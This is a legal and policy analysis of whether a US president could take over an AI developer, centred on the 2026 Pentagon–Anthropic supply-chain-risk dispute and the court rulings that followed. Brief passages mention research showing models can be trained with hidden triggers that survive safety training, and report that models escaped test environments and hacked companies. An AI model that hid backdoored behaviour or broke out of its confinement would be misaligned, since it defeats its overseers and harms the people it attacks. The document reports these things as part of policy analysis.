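A president who wanted to rescue an AI developer would find some of the old legal routes closed. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been allowed to make emergency loans only through programs open to many borrowers. The Treasury's power to buy troubled assets, which it used to rescue General Motors, expired the same year, and conservatorship is for financial companies. Such a rescue would probably need a new act of Congress or a broad reading of the Defense Production Act's investment powers.

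Electricity and land give the government some leverage. The newsletter *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs* describes a proposal for developers to trade shares for federal land, faster energy permits, grid access and security clearances. This trade would attract a company that could not find power elsewhere. But developers can also build on private land, and states and regional grid operators decide many grid connections.

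The federal government has much more control over chip exports than over chip sales within the country. Nvidia and AMD agreed in 2025 to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China because they needed export licenses. A US developer needs no license to buy the same chips for a data center in Texas, so a president would have to use the Defense Production Act to restrict the developer's supply.

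Permission to release a model is probably the closest parallel to the U.S. Steel case, because even a healthy company may be unable to do business without the government's approval. The legal basis is much weaker for AI models, however, since Nippon needed clearance under a statute, while Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 only asked developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. A developer could in principle have refused, at the risk of losing contracts and goodwill.

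If the government required a developer to hand over shares before releasing a model, the developer could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The Supreme Court held that officials could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop in return for being allowed to sell the rest. The Court distinguished an earlier case in which pesticide makers had to disclose safety data to get a product approved, and remarked that raisins are not dangerous. The government would say that a powerful AI model is more like a pesticide. That comparison would help it justify demanding test results, but not a 5 percent shareholding, which does nothing to make a model safer. *Horne* would not help a developer that had volunteered the shares, as OpenAI proposed to do.

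## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration tried to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, change the terms on which it supplied the armed forces. In four days, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against the company, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and announced a supply chain risk designation. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets the government exclude the supplier from federal work. Neither President Trump nor Defense Secretary Hegseth is known to have suggested seizing the company.

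### The two restrictions

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using versions built for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

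Anthropic gave military users more freedom than it gave commercial customers. Military users could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. But the usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of the restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording.

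Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the restriction on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

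The Pentagon answered that the military must already obey the law and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, objected to a December suggestion from Anthropic's leaders that the Pentagon could call them during an operation to ask for an exception. Joel Thayer made a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

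Thayer's argument is stronger against the surveillance restriction, because Anthropic was saying that the law permits too much, which is normally for Congress to decide. The restriction on autonomous weapons was closer to a manufacturer's warning that its product is unsuitable for a job, although the Pentagon could reply that it tests its own weapons. Either way, no law required Anthropic to sell or the Pentagon to buy, so they could have ended the relationship when the talks failed.

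### The February 24 ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

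These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied that it was essential. A government could reasonably force a supplier it distrusts to keep delivering a product it needs while it looks for a replacement. But a supply chain risk designation concerns sabotage, and it would be strange to compel a suspected saboteur to keep supplying classified systems.

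Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The government never issued a DPA order.

### What the DPA could have compelled

Before the deadline, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that what such an order could lawfully require depended on whether the government wanted earlier access to Claude, the same Claude without the contractual limits, or a retrained model (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026).

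**Priority access.** The government has a very strong case for issuing an ordinary priority order under the Defense Production Act, and agencies regularly use such orders to buy software and computer services. Anthropic could object to the delivery date or insist on its usual terms, but after Biden used the act to impose a reporting duty on AI companies, it could hardly argue that the act does not cover AI. A priority order would not have helped Hegseth, though, because Anthropic was already supplying Claude and the Pentagon was not complaining about delays.

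Hegseth probably wanted Claude without the contractual limits. The government's best argument is that removing a clause from a contract changes only the terms of sale, because the model keeps the same weights and abilities. The act also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, which could include that no usage policy applies.

Facts that later came out in court support this argument. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude or technically enforce its policy on their systems. The restrictions were therefore only a promise by the Pentagon, and an order would have released it from that promise without any engineering work. Anthropic had also relaxed its terms for the military and offered to drop most of the rest, which makes it harder to argue that the terms were a fixed part of the product.

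Anthropic's best reply is that its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous killing are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody Claude without them. Either point could be a ground for refusing the order under the Commerce Department's regulations. Both restrictions had been in every version of the military policy. Anthropic could add that allocation has historically meant dividing up scarce goods such as copper and aluminum. Computing power is scarce in that sense, but permission to use a model in a certain way is not.

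Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government, while Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the act, thought neither side was sure to win. I would put the government's odds close to even, because a court would have little precedent for using allocation to rewrite a contract. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War.

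Some of Claude's limits come from its training, so removing the contract terms would not necessarily remove every refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. If the military versions had refused tasks that the Pentagon wanted done, the government might have demanded retraining.

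The government could justify that demand by citing the act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. It could also rely on the power Trump used for his ventilator order to General Motors. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read that power to cover products that a company does not ordinarily make.

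Anthropic would answer that a retrained model is a new product, and that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to let presidents order companies to invent things. Baker reads the DPA this way, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, issued four days before the ultimatum, supports that reading. Rozenshtein also compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, saying the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, while the DPA expressly authorizes some compulsion.

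A retraining order would also raise a free speech question. If a developer's choices about how its model answers are editorial decisions, the government would be forcing the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic decisions about what users see are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Anthropic would probably win against a retraining order in peacetime, mainly on the statute. The free speech argument is less certain, because the government could say it wants a working tool and does not care what views the tool expresses.

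Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by ignoring a DPA order, since willful refusal is a crime. Bullock expected it to comply under protest and ask a judge within days for a temporary order blocking it. Rozenshtein suggested that Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic was willing to take the risk, and the government chose not to test its own legal argument.

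The Pentagon also had less need to compel Anthropic than its threat suggested. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

### The February 27 orders and the March designations

Trump announced the break with Anthropic on social media at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. He called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Agencies with no military role, including the one that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, soon cut off access.

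A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and told his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, both military contractors, supply Anthropic with computing, so this order could have stopped Anthropic from operating if officials had enforced it literally.

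Both men also said that Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon during the transition. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate. This was the closest the government came to compelling service, and neither man cited a statute in his post that allowed it. Amodei had already offered to help with a transition, so the question of whether the government could compel service never reached a court.

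On March 3 Hegseth signed designations under two different laws, and Anthropic received formal notice the next day. Michael had written the supporting analysis, a four-page memorandum dated March 2, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Yet on March 4 Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

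Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the two laws have different routes for review.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization law of 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Purchases covered | Technology for the military's national security systems | Information technology that agencies buy more generally |
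| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Advance notice to the company | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, with no trial court first |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld by two votes to one, September 25 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on March 26. In August she ruled against the government on most of the case without a trial, because the main facts were not in dispute. She emphasized that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but she objected to the additional penalties.

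She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Amodei had criticized the Pentagon's position in an essay, an interview and his February 26 statement. The next day, Hegseth and Trump attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

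The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. This is its best argument, since Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without being punished, and the break came only when it rejected the terms. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances. Officials first raised a supply chain risk after the dispute became public.

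When the government acts as a customer, courts give it more freedom to react to a contractor's speech, as in the Kansas trash hauler's case. Lin held that this lenient test did not apply, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went far beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would lose even under it.

Lin also held, for practical as well as legal reasons, that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. An exchange of letters might have corrected Michael's mistake.

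The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, so no emergency justified skipping the notice. Her answer on urgency is convincing, but testing does not eliminate the risk. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that developers can train a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove this behavior.

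Lin held that a supplier does not become an "adversary" under Section 3252 by openly insisting on contract terms. She read the law as aimed at covert sabotage, and a Lawfare analysis had likewise argued that Congress wrote it for threats from foreign adversaries. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

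### Why the Youngstown argument failed

Anthropic also argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. This was the Youngstown argument in its simplest form, and the only one of Anthropic's five claims that failed completely.

Part of the problem was how Anthropic presented its argument. The company mentioned four procurement statutes in passing but did not claim that Trump had violated any of them in particular. Lin applied *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds the authority a statute gives him does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded any constitutional power of his own. Lin thought the company's brief references to the procurement laws and to Congress's control of spending did not show this.

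The steel case also differs in an important way, because Truman ordered an official to take over private companies' property, while Trump told his own agencies what to stop using. A president has much more constitutional authority over his subordinates than over steel mills. A better-developed claim might have rested on the argument that Congress has already decided how agencies may exclude suppliers, which would place the directive in Jackson's category where presidential power is weakest. But a court would still have had to decide how much of purchasing policy the president controls without Congress.

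Hegseth's order to private contractors was much closer to Truman's seizure, because he was directing companies' dealings with each other without a statute that authorized it. The government conceded that he had no authority for the order. Lin struck it down under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies' decisions, so she did not need to rely on Youngstown.

Youngstown still helped Anthropic when the government objected that a court could not declare the president's directive unlawful. Lin cited the case in allowing relief against the agencies that carried out the directive. The steel companies had likewise sued Sawyer instead of Truman.

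### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit, which considered only the designation under the 2018 law, refused in April to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict.

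On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. They found that the Pentagon had "ample support" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas held that continued use of Claude in military systems could present a national security risk of the kind the law covers, and that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

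His questions at the May hearing help explain the result. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he was willing to set aside the insults and the fear that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely, but the Pentagon would still be relying on a model whose behavior nobody can fully predict. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might introduce new red lines later.

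The 2018 law made this reasoning easier because it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objected in its rehearing request that the ruling allows a designation without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

By Anthropic's account, the majority also excused the lack of advance notice as a harmless error. Hegseth had used a single sentence to claim an urgent national security interest. The majority found no evidence of retaliation either, although Lin had found direct evidence of it in a closely related decision by the same official.

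Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. Her dissent concerned the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did meet it, but that would have been a reason to join the majority.)

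The majority has good reason to say that judges are poorly placed to predict how an AI model will behave in war. But every large AI model is opaque, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. If opacity is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any AI developer. If the difference is instead that the Pentagon trusts Anthropic less, the court needed to explain why an openly stated contract term suggests that a company will secretly manipulate its product. Lin's reading of the motive seems better to me, because Hegseth announced the designation in the same post in which he attacked Anthropic's ideology.

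### Where matters stood in December 2026

The two rulings left Anthropic with most of its business but no assurance of Pentagon work. Lin's judgment removed the government-wide ban and the order to private contractors. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Defense contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers.

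Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and no decision was publicly known by early December. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with Lin's findings gives the judges another reason to take this one. The government had also appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No appeals court is known to have reviewed her August judgment.

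Relations were less hostile outside court. In April, Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. But in early June the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The government was trying to keep access to Anthropic's technology while defending its right to exclude the company.

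### The same pressure as in 1962?

Trump and Hegseth used several of Kennedy's methods against the steel companies, but in a more formal and more public way.

| Method | Steel companies, 1962 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Kennedy's news conference | Social media posts by Trump and Hegseth |
| Threat of legal action | A grand jury on price-fixing and FBI interviews | Threats of a DPA order and of civil and criminal consequences, with no such order or prosecution known |
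| Federal purchases | The Pentagon moved some steel orders to companies with lower prices | A ban across the government and two designations |
| Other suppliers | Officials telephoned companies that had not raised prices | OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms |
| The company's business partners | No boycott | Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic |
| Private negotiation | Clark Clifford met Roger Blough | Michael exchanged drafts with Amodei until March 4 |
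| Possible legislation | A bill to cancel the price increase for 90 days | No bill played a part |
| Court review | None | Two lawsuits, with opposite results |
| Outcome | The companies withdrew the increase within days | Anthropic kept both restrictions |

Competition explains much of the difference in outcome. OpenAI could take over Anthropic's military work, but Anthropic's other customers had no reason to leave, whereas U.S. Steel's customers did once Inland held its prices. Hegseth's order to contractors can be seen as an attempt to create similar commercial pressure on Anthropic. It had some effect before Lin blocked it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

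The concession was also harder to make than withdrawing a price increase. Anthropic told the court that removing the two restrictions would erode its founding purpose. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100 million a year, while it estimated that the penalties together would cost it billions in 2026. The threat to its other business was therefore much more serious than the loss of the contract, and this threat had the weakest legal support of any part of the government's campaign.

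Kennedy issued no order that U.S. Steel could challenge, and Clifford warned Blough in private. Hegseth published much the same warning as an order, and Judge Lin used his and Trump's words as evidence of their motive. If the Pentagon had let the contract end and quietly bought from other developers, Anthropic would have had much less to challenge in court.

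## How readily a president would take control of an AI company

The Trump administration penalized Anthropic for refusing its terms, but neither Trump nor Hegseth publicly proposed taking the company over. Whether a later president would go further depends partly on why seizures stopped after 1952. If the Supreme Court's ruling stopped them, it protects AI companies too. If they stopped mainly because strikes became rare, their end is weak evidence about how a president would treat an AI company, because a president would want control of one for reasons other than ending a strike.

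### Why seizures stopped

The ruling is the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't explain why presidents left the surviving seizure laws unused. The Selective Service Act was in force throughout the Vietnam War, and a president who seized a plant under it would have had Congress behind him. Presidents did act as if the ruling bound them. Truman asked Congress for power to take back the steel mills in June 1952, Kennedy's advisers drafted a bill to cancel the 1962 price increase, and Carter's officials considered asking Congress for power to seize the coal mines in 1978. But Truman had also asked Congress for power over the mines in March 1950, two years before the ruling. If the ruling is the main reason seizures stopped, an AI company is fairly safe until Congress passes a law that clearly covers it.

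The lapse of the wartime statutes fits the timing better. Truman made 28 seizures between April 1945 and August 1946, all while the War Labor Disputes Act was in force. The act's seizure power ended that December, and over the next five years he seized little besides railroads, which he could still take under the 1916 law. Most of the decline therefore came before the Supreme Court ruled in 1952. If the lapse explains the decline, a new seizure law could bring the practice back quickly.

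Strikes declined too late to be the main reason presidents stopped seizing companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts work stoppages of at least 1,000 workers, recorded 470 in 1952, involving about 2.7 million people, and 424 in 1974. The number fell to 187 in 1980 and 5 in 2009, before rising to 31 in 2024, with about 270,000 workers. Presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon faced roughly 200 to 400 large strikes a year and seized no private plants. Recent presidents have had little occasion to seize one because large strikes have become rare. That rarity would do little to protect an AI company, whose most likely dispute with the government is over what its owner will sell.

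Presidents also had easier ways to get most of what they wanted. Eisenhower's 1959 injunction let the government avoid the compensation and the wage dispute that came with a seizure. Later presidents got results from a priority order, a rescue loan or a telephone call about a golden share. The 1978 coal strike is the hardest case for this explanation, because the miners ignored the court order and Carter still seized nothing. But the miners approved a new contract a week after the order lapsed, so nobody knows what he would have done in a longer strike.

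The best explanation probably combines three of these. Congress let most of the seizure powers expire, the Court stopped presidents from replacing them with inherent power, and other instruments worked well enough that presidents rarely missed the power to seize. If so, an AI company would be most exposed to seizure if those instruments failed while a seizure law applied. The Anthropic dispute only partly met these conditions, because although pressure did not change the company's terms, the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI and xAI instead.

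### A base rate, and how far to trust it

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of an event that has rarely or never happened. It adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. There is no known seizure of an industrial plant in the 74 years from 1953 to 2026, so the estimate for the next year is (0 + 1)/(74 + 2), or about 1.3 percent.

Each year without a seizure makes the record longer, so the chance of no seizure over five years is 75/76 × 76/77 × 77/78 × 78/79 × 79/80, which cancels to 75/80. The chance of at least one seizure is therefore 5/80, or about 6 percent.

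The answer changes a great deal with what one counts.

| Events counted | Years with an event | Chance next year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures since 1953 | 0 of 74 | 1.3 percent | 6 percent |
| Seizures and the rescues of 1984, 2008 and 2009 | 3 of 74 | 5.3 percent | 23 percent |
| The same, with Conrail in 1976 | 4 of 74 | 6.6 percent | 28 percent |
| Seizures since 1941 | 9 of 86 | 11.4 percent | 45 percent |

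The government set up Conrail to take over bankrupt railroads in the Northeast. Like the later rescues, this gave it control of businesses that could not survive alone. Such cases help show whether officials will end up running an AI company, but not whether a president will take over a healthy company against its will. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump considered a government takeover of Spirit Airlines in 2026, but the two sides could not agree on a deal and the airline closed. He is not known to have tried to force a takeover.

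The figures have other weaknesses. Starting the first row right after the last seizure lowers its estimate. The last row includes a world war and a statute written for strikes, which raise its estimate. The rescues of 2008 and 2009 belonged to one financial crisis, but the rule treats them as independent. All four rows cover every company in the country, not just AI developers. If a quarter of future seizures involved AI developers, the 6 percent in the first row would fall to about 1.6 percent.

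The record of past seizures may not apply to AI companies. Presidents mostly seized companies to restart production that a strike had stopped, whereas a president would take over an AI company to control what its AI can do or to keep others from getting it. For that motive, nuclear technology is a closer precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all the country's fissile material, and Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954. But the government had built the nuclear industry with its own money during the war, so there were few private owners to displace. AI developers have private investors and many paying customers, who would object. One imperfect precedent is not enough to estimate a probability, but it is a reason to treat 6 percent as a starting point and to ask what a president would gain from control.

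### What the government would have to run

In 1952 the government needed almost nothing new to run the steel mills. Secretary Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents as managers, the furnaces were already in place, and the workers wanted to keep their jobs. An AI developer has fewer assets that officials could occupy, and other parties control the important ones.

Officials would first want the model's weights, which are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about 27 minutes. The government would also need the software that spreads the model across thousands of chips, and people who know how to maintain it.

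A court ruling would protect an AI company less than it protected the steel companies in 1952, because officials could quickly copy the weights of the company's models. Truman's government held the mills for almost eight weeks, and the owners got them back intact when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Even if a judge blocked the seizure of an AI company within days, officials might already have the weights. The judge could order them to delete every copy, but it would be hard to verify that they had.

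**Computing capacity.** A copy of a model's weights is useless without chips to run it. Developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, so officials would have to take over those contracts and pay the bills, or find other data centers with suitable hardware. The government could run a model for a few thousand analysts on a small part of a large developer's capacity. Training the next model would take far more, and officials would have to decide which customers to cut off.

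The government could not make researchers stay after it took control of an AI company, and competitors would hire many of them. Losing them would matter less if AI took over most of the research, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects. The government would then depend on a few people who know how to supervise the models, and on the models doing what officials ask.

**Security.** *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes the best-known case for a government AI project. He wants a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and he expects the government to guard the data centers. But many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and the government normally grants security clearances only to Americans. Anthropic's facility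 clearance took 18 months. A president who imposed such rules in a week would probably lose a large part of the company's team.

If the executives cooperated, most of these problems would shrink, because officials could leave them in charge as Sawyer did. But then the president could probably get what he wanted through a contract, without seizing the company.

A president who only wanted to stop a model would face a much simpler task, because he would need the cloud companies to turn off the servers but would not need the researchers. The practical obstacles therefore protect an AI company much better against a government that wants to use its technology than against one that wants to shut it down.

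### Those who expect a state-led project

Aschenbrenner offered his argument mainly as a prediction. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

He gave several reasons. Superintelligence would be the most powerful military technology, and he thought no chief executive or nonprofit board should command it. Private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies without help from US intelligence agencies. The government would also have to make hard choices quickly, such as whether to delay training for three months to check a model's safety while a rival was catching up. He doubted that ordinary regulation could cope with this, but admitted he was not confident a government project would be competent either.

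His two main comparisons were Covid-19 and the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. In both, officials did little for months and then did a great deal at once. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of a model hacking critical systems by itself, to prompt similarly sudden action on AI policy.

Aschenbrenner did not think the project had to involve "literal nationalization". He thought it could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture in which the leading developers "voluntarily" merged. The history supports him. Even for the Manhattan Project, which built a secret weapon in wartime, the government mostly hired companies instead of seizing them. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant for its costs plus a one-dollar fee.

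By December 2026, part of the forecast had come true. Models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and officials were alarmed. No merger or national project had become public, but his deadline had not yet passed.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on how the government could set up and secure a superintelligence program, gives espionage even more weight. It describes all the leading US developers as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim about spies. Even if it is right, it supports compulsory security rules for private developers about as strongly as it supports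 a government project.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might give a president a more legal way to centralize AI development, without nationalizing any company. The government would require companies to accept its contracts, and it would control how computing power is distributed. If it took enough of that computing power, nobody else could train the most advanced models.

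This is a better use of the act than an order to hand over a company's weights, because it resembles how officials divided up metals during the Korean War. The president would still have to find that chips were scarce and essential to defense. After the 2026 tariff ruling, a court would probably be skeptical of a plan whose real purpose was to shut down private research. The plan would also leave each developer with the models it already had.

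Other people want public ownership whether or not there is a race with China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and writes in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that it "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". The comparison fits models that could help make weapons or attack infrastructure better than it fits the ordinary business uses that bring in much of the companies' revenue. A state that owned the models would also be hard to restrain.

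### What company leaders have said

Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, has been the loudest in the industry in warning other executives about nationalization. In March 2026 he said nationalization would follow if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and turned its back on the military. Elon Musk replied, "Good point." Around the same time, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, according to Futurism.

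In June Karp said in an interview that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading developers, Fortune (2026) reported. He said he had been telling the heads of large technology companies this for six months.

These remarks are better evidence of executives' fears than of officials' plans. Palantir sells software to the armed forces, so Karp gains when AI developers cooperate with the military. But he identified a motive that a strictly legal analysis leaves out, which is that a president could find seizure popular if many voters blamed AI companies for the loss of their jobs. Steelmakers in 1952 did not tell the public that their product would put most office workers out of a job. Still, most Americans disapproved when Roosevelt seized Montgomery Ward.

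### Gradual control without a seizure

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with AI companies. On September 29, 2026, it announced an executive order on superintelligence and an industry accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

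In early December the companies and a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force agreed on a schedule. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

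A company's promise to the government is not entirely voluntary when the government can cancel its contracts. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of his vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. Anthropic is now making safety commitments to the task force while its lawyers fight the designation in court.

This arrangement gives officials some influence over how developers work and requires almost nothing from the government. It resembles Kennedy's guideposts more than Truman's seizure, and it shares their weakness, because a company can appoint an auditor on time and then give the auditor little to do. If the accord fails to prevent a serious accident, officials will have a stronger case for compulsion.

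### Those who oppose or doubt government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that people have demanded political control in every major technological revolution. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the reasons are always much the same: safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth. The pattern is real, but it does not show whether the government should control AI. Congress imposed strict public control on nuclear materials, and few people now think private companies should have been free to sell them.

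*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues, against Aschenbrenner, that large-scale nationalization is costly and that a state can keep its secrets and its technological lead without it. Its examples are electricity, explosives, steel, computing and the internet, which are all essential to military power. Private companies developed and still supply most of them, and the government is often not the largest customer.

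Although Truman seized the steel mills in wartime, he meant only to keep them running until the strike was settled, so the case still supports the argument against permanent ownership. The main disagreement is over whether AI is like electricity, which many companies can supply, or like a weapon that gives its first owner a decisive lead. If several developers stay within months of one another, the government can remain a customer, but Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months could decide a war.

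Opposition also comes from people close to the administration. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Bernie Sanders's ownership plan in June 2026, but he also blamed AI executives for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment. He said he could "almost support" the plan "as a stupidity tax", according to Fortune (2026). Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, mocked Republicans in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) for accepting public stakes in companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Neither party's general views on free markets now predict very well how it would react to a takeover.

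### The bills before Congress

Three proposals dominated the debate in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table also includes two earlier bills relevant to direct control.

| Bill and main sponsors | What the government could do | Main limit |
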